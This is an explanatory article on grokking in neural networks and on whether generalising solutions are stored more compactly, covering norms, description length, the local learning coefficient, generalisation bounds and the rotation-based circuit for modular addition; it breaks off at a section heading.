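# Grokking and whether knowledge that generalises is stored more compactly in a neural network

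## What grokking is and what it is said to show

Grokking is a pattern in the training of some neural networks. The network gets all its training examples right but keeps failing on new ones for a long time. Then, with no new data, it starts getting the new ones right too. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in January 2022 and took the name from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understanding something so fully that one merges with it.

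Many researchers explain grokking by compactness. In their account, memorised answers take up a lot of a network while the rule behind them takes up little, and continued training replaces the memorised answers with the rule. Some extend the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and suppose that knowledge that generalises takes up less of the model than memorised knowledge does.

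### Weights, loss and test data

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers, called the training data, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The program then changes every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Each round is one step, and a training run may take thousands or millions of steps.

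A network with a low training loss may have learned the pattern in the examples, or it may have stored the answers one by one. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as test data, which are not used to adjust the weights. A network generalises if it does well on the test data, and has overfitted if it does well on the training data but badly on the test data. In ordinary training, the test loss falls alongside the training loss for a while and then starts to rise. Engineers typically stop training at that point, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

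The parameter norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it depends mostly on the large weights. Google's *Overfitting*, a lesson for beginners, gives the example of a model whose six weights are 0.2, −0.5, 5.0, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 26.83, of which the weight of 5.0 contributes 93 percent, and the norm is about 5.2.

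Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the data. If a weight helps with the training answers, the loss keeps restoring it; otherwise it keeps shrinking. Under the most common settings in the 2022 experiments, the fraction was one thousandth, so a weight that the loss no longer restored would lose nearly two-thirds of its size in 1,000 steps.

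### A table with blanks

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 11 + 2 = 1. On a clock with only the numbers 0 to 4, the sum 2 + 4 runs past the end and comes out as 1. All the sums on this small clock fit in a table of 25 cells. Suppose a network gets 13 of them as training data and has to fill in the rest:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
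| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | ? | ? |

The network can bring its training loss close to zero with a memorising solution, which stores the 13 answers but doesn't help with the blank at 2 + 4. If the network instead learns to add and wrap around, it gets the 13 cells right and also fills every blank correctly, so this is called a generalising solution. Both solutions give the same training answers, so those answers can't show which one the network has learned.

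Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that the blanks in such tasks are a random sample of the same table. A network that fails on them has therefore failed to capture the rule, since the blanks are the same kind of question as the entries it was trained on.

### The 2022 experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used much larger tables of the same type, covering about a dozen operations. Most of the tables used a clock with 97 numbers, which for addition gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The network was a small transformer, the design that large language models also use, with two layers and about 400,000 weights (excluding those that encode the symbols). Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11. In each run, they trained the network on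 a random fraction of the cells and tested it on the rest.

Their best-known run used division, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y on the 97-number clock. The network trained on half the cells and got nearly all of them right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so anyone following the usual practice of stopping when test loss rises would have ended the run long before the network generalised. According to Quanta Magazine, the discovery was an accident, made when a team member went on holiday and forgot to switch off a run.

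The delay before a network generalises depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on part of a table that gives the result of combining any two of the 120 reorderings of five objects. When the training set was about 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Over five points, that compounds to a factor of between five and eight. The networks still reached 100 percent test accuracy, and the time they needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. The long delay occurs when the training set is close to the smallest from which the network can generalise in the time allowed.

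On the same table of reorderings, with a limit of 100,000 steps, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. Pulling the weights back towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because small weights suit these tasks. Weight decay cannot be a complete explanation of grokking, because the most famous example, the million-step division run, did not use it. Power and colleagues left it out of that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

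In another experiment, they scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, so that no rule could produce them. The networks still reached 100 percent on the training data, in about the same time. The networks evidently had far more room than they needed to memorise the whole training set, so lack of space was not why they learned the rule. With up to 1,000 scrambled answers they still generalised almost as well as before, which means that they held both the rule and a list of exceptions. Networks do not always keep such exceptions. Quanta Magazine describes a later experiment at the University of Maryland in which networks that had grokked went on to correct the errors in their training data.

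### How dependable the delay is

Later work has reproduced the delay many times and shown that it disappears easily. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained networks on addition with 97 numbers, using 1,882 cells for training and 7,527 for testing. Their five transformer runs, which all used weight decay and differed only in their random starting point, fitted the training data within 2,000 to 4,000 steps and generalised between steps 32,000 and 80,000. A plainer two-layer network was less reliable. Of its five runs, one took 212,000 steps to generalise and another had not generalised when training ended at 400,000.

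In the two-layer run that they present as the standard case, test accuracy was about 20 percent before the jump. They describe this as near chance, but random guessing among 97 answers would score about 1 percent. The gap probably arises because this network adds its encodings of the two inputs before doing anything else, so it must give 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer. About a fifth of the test cells are mirror images of training cells, so the network could score 20 percent by memorising the training cells, without learning addition.

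Manir and Rupa also found that weight decay works only within a narrow range. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) mapped such a range in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* by training more than a thousand small networks on a simpler task. The networks had to determine whether the first three digits in a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks memorised the training data but did not generalise. With more, they memorised first and generalised later. With more still, training and test loss fell together, without a delay, and beyond that the networks learned nothing.

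Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, studied the delay mathematically in a much simpler model, ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data while penalising large weights. They proved that this model can overfit early, predict badly for a long time afterwards and eventually reach an error as small as one likes, and that suitable settings lengthen the delay or remove it. They call grokking a consequence of specific training conditions.

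So the delay is a practical help to research rather than a deep fact about learning. Because the network memorises first and generalises later, an investigator can examine the same network on the same task before and after the change, with its training answers equally good both times.

### Three claims

The idea that neural networks store generalisable knowledge more compactly contains three separate claims. A solution is "compact" here, roughly, if it takes few bits to write down.

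1. The generalising solution is more compact than the memorising one.
2. Training reaches the generalising solution because it is more compact.
3. The same holds for what large language models know.

Writers often treat these claims as one. *Grokking as Simplification*, by Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, attributes grokking to compression, which can mean both that one solution is more compact than the other and that compression causes the network to move between them. Each claim can be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

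The comparison of the two solutions is easy to support informally, because a list of answers gets longer with every training example and a rule does not. In the task with thirty digits, Pearce and colleagues found many large weights spread over all the digits while the network was memorising, and weights close to zero on the 27 irrelevant digits once it had generalised. But a rule that is short on paper need not be compact inside a network. For one of the operations in the 2022 experiments, x³ + xy² + y on the 97-number clock, the networks never generalised, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. This could mean that these networks have no compact way to express the formula, or that a compact version exists and training did not reach it in the time allowed.

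That ambiguity is why the cause should be treated as a separate claim. The rule might be the more compact solution even if training arrives at it for some other reason. Zhao shows that modular addition has a compact solution but notes that this does not prove training must find it quickly. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) reports that transformers become simpler internally as they generalise, but offers its causal explanation as a hypothesis about those transformers, "not a proof about SGD" (a standard training procedure). Conversely, training might generally tend towards compact solutions, but on some tasks the rule might not be the compact one. With only a handful of examples, a list of the answers may well be shorter than any rule, and the same tendency would then keep the network memorising.

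Most of the practical interest in grokking concerns language models, where the word is used more loosely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the small experiments to suggest that longer training can bring "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding" without more data, which is attractive when developers are running short of good human text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. They report that the models memorise until their capacity is full, at which point "grokking" begins. However, they compare training sets of increasing size rather than following one long run on the same data, and a lack of capacity triggers the change, whereas the networks of 2022 had capacity to spare. Whether delayed generalisation in the original sense occurs in language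 models at all is a separate question.

Others are more cautious about the small experiments. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), which bases a theory of intelligence on compression, uses grokking only as an idealised illustration. Its argument does not depend on grokking, because nobody has shown that it happens universally on natural data. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of what networks now do.

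Language models could store general skills compactly even if small networks grok for some unrelated reason. The compactness account could also be entirely right about small networks and still not apply to language models, because much of what a language model knows follows no rule. For example, no operation generates composers' birthdays the way addition generates all 9,409 cells of an addition table.

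## What it means for a solution to be compact

To test whether a rule takes up less of a network than a list of answers, researchers have to measure how much each takes up. They use several measures, which can disagree. For example, a network's weights can shrink while it stores as much as before, and a network can use many weights to store very little.

Measuring "few bits to write down" also requires a tolerance, which is a chosen limit on how much the loss may rise. Slightly different weights give almost the same answers, so the weights don't have to be written down exactly. The measure is the number of bits needed to specify them closely enough to keep the rise in loss within the tolerance.

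### Norm, pruning and rank

The parameter norm is the easiest measure to compute, and weight decay acts on it directly, so several explanations of grokking rely on it. But it does not measure information. In many networks, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, passes the total on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If such a neuron has one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3, a positive input x contributes 6x to the next layer. Changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves the contribution at 6x, so the network's outputs stay the same, but the norm of the two weights rises from 3.6 to 20.

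Small weights can also store a lot of information. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) gives the capacity of a single weight as the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. A weight between 0 and 1 that must be accurate to the nearest thousandth holds about 10 bits. If the weight shrinks to a tenth of its size but the network needs one more decimal place, it still holds about 10 bits. Weight decay limits the range but not the precision, and DeMoss and colleagues report that networks did keep detail in the finer digits.

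Pruning measures a solution by the number of weights it needs rather than its size in bits. An investigator sets the least important weights to zero and counts how many must remain to keep the loss within the tolerance. This count ignores how precisely the remaining weights must be set and how many bits it takes to record which ones remain. If a tenth of the 400,000 weights in the 2022 transformer remained, recording which ones would take about 188,000 bits, not including their values. The answers in that network's training half of the division table take only about 31,000 bits. Pruning also misses repetition, since a thousand weights with the same value may all be necessary even though one number and a count describe them.

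Rank measures some of that repetition. The weights between two layers form a grid of numbers, or matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. A 128 by 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but if its rank is 10, two thinner matrices with 6,400 entries between them reproduce it exactly. Trained matrices contain noise, which technically gives them full rank, so DeMoss and colleagues use an effective rank that takes the strength of each pattern into account. It is close to 1 if a single pattern dominates and equals the full rank if all patterns are equally strong. Rank also misses some kinds of simplicity, since the matrix that copies its input unchanged has full rank even though one line of text describes it.

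### Description length

Description length measures all of these savings in bits. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) explains it with a sender and a receiver. The receiver already has the training questions and knows the network's design. The sender has to transmit the answers in as few bits as possible.

In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the weights and then whatever the receiver still needs to get from the network's predictions to the true answers. An answer to which the network gives a probability p costs log2(1/p) bits. It costs nothing if the network is certain of it, and three bits if the network gives it a chance of one in eight. The total is

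description length = bits for the weights + sum of log2(1/p) over the training answers.

The second part is the usual training loss, expressed in bits. The minimum description length principle is to prefer the solution with the smallest total. As DeMoss and colleagues point out, a lookup table does not reduce the total. It brings the second part down to zero, but the table takes as many bits as the answers did. A rule reduces the total if it is shorter than the answers it replaces.

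Random answers can hardly be compressed. Blier and Ollivier prove that the chance that any program can save more than 11 bits on a list of random answers is below one in a thousand, however long the list is, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. This limit applies to the experiment in which Power and colleagues scrambled training equations. A thousand random answers, each drawn from 97 possible numbers, take about 6,600 bits to store, whatever method the network uses.

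The ideal form of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a program that prints a million random digits has to contain the digits. No procedure can compute this length in general. A compressed file together with its decompressor is such a program, so their combined size is an upper limit. But nobody can verify that something has a large Kolmogorov complexity, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If the smallest compressed version of a network anyone has found takes a million bits, including the decompressor, the network needs no more than that, but an untried method may compress it further.

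Whether a network counts as compressing its training answers can depend on the code used. The 60,000 training answers in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, take 199,000 bits to send uncompressed. Blier and Ollivier collected published results for pruned and quantised networks and found that the weights alone took more than 400,000 bits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the weights took more than 14 million bits, compared with 166,000 for the uncompressed answers. Under these codes, networks that correctly classify 98 percent of the digits and 93 percent of the photographs do not compress the answers.

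Blier and Ollivier then used a prequential code, in which the sender never transmits the weights. Both sides start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits a first block of answers uncompressed, and both sides train their copies on it. The sender then uses the trained copy's predictions to encode the second block, both sides train on the two blocks together, and so on. The receiver ends up with all the answers and the trained network, because both sides ran the same training. With this code the MNIST answers took 4,100 bits and the CIFAR-10 answers 45,300, using networks at least as accurate as the ones that had seemed to compress nothing.

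### Bits and volume

Bits can also be counted without choosing a compression program. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the settings that match a given solution to within the tolerance fill some fraction f of that space. Suppose the sender and receiver share a long list of random settings. The sender finds the first one that matches the solution, which takes about 1/f tries on average, and transmits its position in the list using about log2(1/f) bits. A solution that fills one part in 1,024 of the space takes 10 bits, and one that fills a millionth takes about 20.

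A compact solution therefore occupies a larger share of weight space than a complicated one, even though "condensed" and "compressed" suggest a smaller share. It fixes fewer weights, and each weight it leaves free enlarges the region it occupies. Take a network of ten weights, each with 1,024 possible values. A memorising solution that needs exact values for all ten weights fills one part in 2^100 of the space and takes 100 bits to specify. A rule that needs exact values for three weights and works with any values of the other seven fills one part in 2^30 and takes 30 bits.

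In a real network the weights have no fixed limits, so the region can be infinite. If a pixel is blank in every image, for example, its weights can take any value without affecting the answers. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) therefore measures each region by the probability that a random starting point would land in it. Starting weights are usually close to zero, so a region far from zero counts for less. The norm is therefore one of several factors that affect this measure.

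Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of a region by moving away from the trained weights in random directions until the network's behaviour changes by a set amount. For a language model with 31 million weights, they put the probability of randomly drawing weights from this region at 1 in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so describing the model this way takes more bits than writing out its weights. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they do not know how accurate their estimates are.

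Comparisons between networks are more useful than the totals. One experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each, one trained normally and the other with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalised worse and ended in a smaller region, so specifying its weights took more bits. This fits the claim that generalising solutions are more compact, though the second network also had more to learn, since it had to fail on the extra images.

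Both regions shrank during training. An untrained network takes the least information to describe, because almost any weights do equally badly. Comparing compactness is therefore informative only for solutions that fit the training data about equally well, as the memorising and generalising solutions do in grokking.

### The local learning coefficient

The size of the region depends on the tolerance, and any particular tolerance is arbitrary. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, measures how fast the region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a law of volumes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same answers. Near a minimum of the loss, the volume V of settings within a tolerance ε follows, apart from a slowly changing factor,

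V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ and so adds λ bits to the cost. A low LLC means that extra accuracy is cheap to specify.

Three networks with two weights each, w₁ and w₂, illustrate this. In the first, the loss is shaped like a bowl, so the weight settings whose loss is within the tolerance form a disc, and its area shrinks in proportion to the tolerance. In the second, w₂ has no effect, so these settings form a long strip. In the third, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so they form a cross along the two axes. The table gives the leading term of the description length at a tolerance of 1/256.

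| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Bits for both weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

If all d weights of a network matter as they do in the bowl, the LLC is d/2 for every solution, so it can't distinguish between them. But the weights of a neural network can move in many directions without changing its answers, so its LLC can be much lower and can differ between solutions. Unlike the norm, the LLC also stays the same when weights of 2 and 3 are turned into 20 and 0.3. Lau and colleagues prove that this holds for any smooth, reversible change in how the weights are written.

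Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to description length. They build a two-part code in which the length of a solution's description is the logarithm of the ratio of the total volume of weight space to the volume within the tolerance. A finer tolerance lengthens the description of the weights but shortens the corrections. With n training examples, a tolerance of about 1/n minimises the total length, and they prove that this total exceeds the code length under the true distribution of the data by about λ log n. The classical theory, which assumes a bowl-shaped loss around the solution, gives (d/2) log n.

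They then ask how coarsely one can round the weights. Rounding to a grid with spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. For the loss to stay within the tolerance, a cell should be no bigger than the region of good settings, which has a volume of about ε^λ. The widest permissible spacing is then ε^(λ/d), and the number of bits per weight is

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log2(1/ε).

Urdshals and colleagues present this step as less formal than the theorem, and the second network in the table shows why. Its region is a long strip, and a square cell with the same area does not fit inside it. Rounding both weights to the same grid requires a cell as narrow as the strip, which takes 4 bits per weight instead of 2. The formula gives the length of a code that uses no bits for the irrelevant weight. Experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary rounding follows the formula in a large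 network. In Urdshals and colleagues' tests on language models, the estimated LLC and the number of rounding levels needed mostly rose together.

Nobody can compute the LLC of a large network exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by moving the weights at random around their trained values, with a pull back towards them, and recording the average rise in loss. The estimates were accurate for purely linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the exact LLC is known from theory. They were also sensible for an image classifier, where training with larger steps or fewer examples per step gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even among runs that all ended with training loss close to zero.

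The estimates are much less reliable for language models. They change with the settings of the random walk, and Urdshals and colleagues list as a problem that the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in a model with a billion weights would mean that 500 bits were enough to halve the error, or one bit for every two million weights. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only within a single model as it trains.

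The LLC is also defined only in the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, so two solutions with the same LLC can fill very different volumes at a tolerance used in practice. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the volume itself. They found that it shrank about as fast as it would if every weight mattered, with an exponent close to d/2, where d is the number of weights. LLC studies treat d/2 as an upper limit that real networks do not reach. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from their method, which either required the network's full predictions to stay the same, instead of only its loss, or cut off the flat directions by counting distant settings less.

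### What compactness guarantees

Compactness matters for generalisation because of a theorem. In the form that DeMoss and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained model. The term 2 log K accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the description ends. The formula uses natural logarithms, so K has to be in nats instead of bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, and Goldblum and colleagues write this conversion factor explicitly.

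The proof of the theorem starts with one model, chosen before anyone looks at the data. The chance that n random examples make its error look lower than it is by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), which is tiny if n is large. But training chooses a model after seeing the data, from an enormous number of candidates, and a bad one might fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the candidates, giving a candidate with a K-bit description a share of 2^(−K). Only a few descriptions are short, so each of those can have a large share, and a lucky fit among them is unlikely. The argument works only if the method of description is fixed before anyone sees the data.

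For example, addition on a clock with 113 numbers has 12,769 possible pairs. Suppose a network trains on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and reaches zero training error. If it does this with a lookup table, each answer takes log2(113), or 6.8 bits, and the table takes about 26,100 bits, or 18,100 nats. Dividing by 2n, or 7,660, gives 2.36, and the square root of that, about 1.5, is the bound on the error rate. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

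Now suppose the network's solution takes only 0.1 bit per training pair, or 383 bits in all. The main term falls to about 0.19, and the two small terms barely change it at 95 percent confidence, so the network gets at most 19 percent of the whole table wrong. Since it makes no mistakes on the training pairs, its error on the others could be up to 27 percent. The guarantee rules out nothing until K falls below about 2.9 bits per pair, which is less than half the size of the lookup table. A description of 383 bits is about as long as 48 typed characters, which is enough for a short program that adds and takes the remainder, but very little for describing a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

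The theorem shows that a small K limits the gap between training and test error, but not that a small gap implies a small K. DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on this same 113-number clock, and the ones with weight decay or stronger restrictions on their weights all generalised. But even after heavy compression, none was small enough for the theorem to guarantee anything. Their compression may have missed a much shorter description, or the networks may have held more information than the rule requires. We cannot tell which from test accuracy, because a network that somehow contained all 12,769 answers as a table, which would take about 87,000 bits, would also pass every test.

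The claim about compactness requires K to describe the weights, not just the function they compute, because any network that answers every pair correctly computes the same function as a one-line program, however untidy its weights are.

With more data, the same K gives a stronger guarantee. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained informative guarantees by leaving the network's design out of K and training models in a restricted form that compresses well. It counted each document as one example, which keeps n small, and its models wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens, the word fragments that these models process, and obtains guarantees for models with up to 70 billion weights. These results show that large language models can be compact relative to the amount of text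 they train on, but they do not separate a model's general knowledge from what it has memorised.

### Compactness measured from the training run

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use the prequential code, in which the sender never transmits the weights. They take the number of bits this code needs for the training answers, subtract the number the fully trained network would need, and call the difference the prequential regret. If sending the answers block by block takes 50,000 bits and the finished network could encode them in 2,000, the regret is 48,000 bits. These extra bits are needed because the finished network isn't available at the start. Blier and Ollivier had already suggested reading the regret as the amount of information about the data in the trained weights.

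Yang and colleagues prove a formal version of that reading. On average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. They measure this length with a code that gives short descriptions to weights that the training procedure often produces when the questions stay fixed and the answers vary. If training involves chance, the bound includes only the information that the weights carry about the answers.

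The theorem requires the network to give the training answers at least as high a probability as would someone who saw only the questions and the trained weights and had to infer which answers had produced those weights. This condition fails if the network fits its training data badly, and it can fail if the network memorises so strongly that the weights nearly identify the answers. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly in a real network, which is a problem for applying the theorem to grokking because the condition may fail during the memorising phase.

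They also derive a limit on test error from the regret, but it is too weak to exclude anything. It applies to a random split of a pool of examples into training and test sets, and it grows with the information needed to specify the split as well as the weights. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. The chance that a random split would put exactly the examples it gets right in the training set is one divided by the number of possible splits. Because the limit includes the information needed to specify the split, it excludes only outcomes less likely than that, so it never excludes this one.

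The case for prequential regret therefore rests on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, varying depth, batch size, weight decay and other settings. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the regret and the gap between training and test performance was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. For an earlier estimate of the information in the weights, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.08. The correlations for regret on CIFAR-100 were also above 0.9. Three networks there had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length. All three had fitted their training data badly, as one would expect from the condition.

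These high correlations partly follow from how the regret is measured. The prequential code encodes each block with a network that has not yet trained on it, so the regret is largely a running total of errors on unseen data. A network that generalises well throughout training will therefore have a low regret almost by definition, however its weights store what it has learned. The experiments show that the regret predicts generalisation well from training data alone, which is useful, but they are weaker evidence that compact weights are the reason a network generalises. They also cover only image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues leave transformers and language data to future work.

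## The compact algorithm inside a network that has learned modular addition

Researchers understand the generalising solution best for modular addition, because they have taken trained networks apart to see how they add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using weight decay and 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 steps. The researchers found that it added numbers by rotating points around a circle.

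### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 4 on the small clock are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, so 2 is at 144 degrees and 4 is at 288. These angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. The number at 72 degrees is 1, so 2 + 4 = 1 on this clock.

The network stores each number as the two coordinates of its point on the circle, a cosine and a sine. To combine two points it uses identities from school trigonometry, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

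cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates of 2 are (−0.809, 0.588) and those of 4 are (0.309, −0.951). The angle-addition identities combine them into (0.309, 0.951), the point at 72 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). It gets this from the combined point by multiplying the first coordinate by cos(wc), the second by sin(wc), and adding the results. For 2 + 4 the scores are:

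| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

The score peaks at the right answer, and the same steps work for any pair, whether or not it was in the training data.

On a clock with 113 numbers, neighbours are about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several circles. On a circle of frequency k, the numbers 0 to 112 go around k times instead of once. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost exactly one full turn. But at frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would get a total of 5 and the answer 8 places away would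 get about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. When they removed the ten patterns that carry the five frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they kept only the five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies.

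### How much shorter than a table

Zhao attributes the saving to shared waves, which can represent the whole addition table without treating its entries as independent. This clock has 56 different frequencies, and specifying which five a network uses takes about 22 bits, compared with 26,100 bits for a lookup table of the training answers.

A real network needs much more than 22 bits to store the rule, however, because it has no built-in cosine function and must store the coordinates of each number separately. With five frequencies, that makes ten values per number, or 1,130 in all. The network also needs weights to combine the points and score the answers. This storage grows with the count of numbers on the clock, while a table grows with the number of pairs. The matrix that connects the 512 neurons to the 113 answers is also approximately low rank. It has 57,856 entries, but Nanda and colleagues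 reproduced it from ten patterns, which take 6,250 values, with an error of less than 0.55 percent of its norm.

Larger clocks need few extra frequencies. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from all the others on a clock with n numbers if

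m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Here ρ is the required probability of success, and δ is the lead the right answer must have, as a fraction of its score. For a 90 percent chance of a 10 percent lead, a clock with 113 numbers needs six frequencies and one with 1,130 numbers needs eight, although the larger clock's table has 100 times as many cells. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size in the experiments. The theorem limits only part of the solution's length, because it does not cover how many neurons each frequency needs, which is still an open question.

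Training finds a solution that is much more compact than a table of answers, but it can have more parts than the task requires. For addition modulo 67, Pearce and colleagues supplied the numbers as points on a single circle and trained a network with five neurons and 20 weights to add perfectly. A network trained from scratch had 3,216 weights and used several frequencies. They explain that using several frequencies lowers the loss without larger weights, which weight decay would penalise. McCracken and colleagues likewise found that networks rarely learn single-frequency solutions, in which the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others.

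If the number of training answers matters, the size of the clock should affect whether a network generalises. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. With 53 numbers, where 30 percent of the pairs is only about 840 answers, networks never generalised under the original weight decay but did when it was five times as strong. With 401 numbers and about 48,000 training answers, they generalised immediately. But networks trained on only 10 percent of the pairs on the 401-number clock memorised the answers and never generalised, even though they had about 16,000 answers, four times as many as in the main experiment. The number of answers therefore can't be the only factor, and the share of the table that the network sees also seems to matter.

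### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final network's frequencies, they could look for them at earlier steps in training, using two measures. To get the restricted loss, they kept only the waves in the network's output that the rule uses at the five key frequencies, and measured how well these did. To get the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data. Deleting these five frequencies should destroy the rule but hardly affect memorised answers, which are spread over all the frequencies.

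| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The generalising circuit grows during the middle phase, well before test accuracy improves. Training and test results stay flat for these 8,000 steps, but the excluded loss rises, which means that the network relies more and more on the key frequencies for training answers it had already memorised without them.

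Test accuracy stays low because the memorised part is still there. On a pair that the network has not seen, the memorised part adds wrong scores to the right ones from the circuit. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything but the key frequencies partway through training, accuracy improved, so the network already contained a more accurate rule than the one its full output followed. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised part, and test accuracy rises sharply.

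The last two phases overlap. The restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, and its curve bends at about the time test loss begins to drop. The circuit is therefore still improving while the memorised part disappears, and both changes probably contribute to the sudden rise in test accuracy.

The two measures are also limited because they require knowledge of the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, describes grokking as the setting where such measures have worked most completely, but notes that researchers typically derive them from the final mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. The measures show that the circuit was growing, but they don't predict when a network will generalise. In the five runs by Nanda and colleagues, memorisation always finished by about step 1,400, while the timing of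 the other two phases varied between runs.

Pearce and colleagues avoid this problem with a parity task in which only the first three of thirty digits matter, so the irrelevant weights are known in advance. Most of the weights changed smoothly as the network moved from memorising to generalising. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last weights attached to the irrelevant digits.

### A few neurons take over

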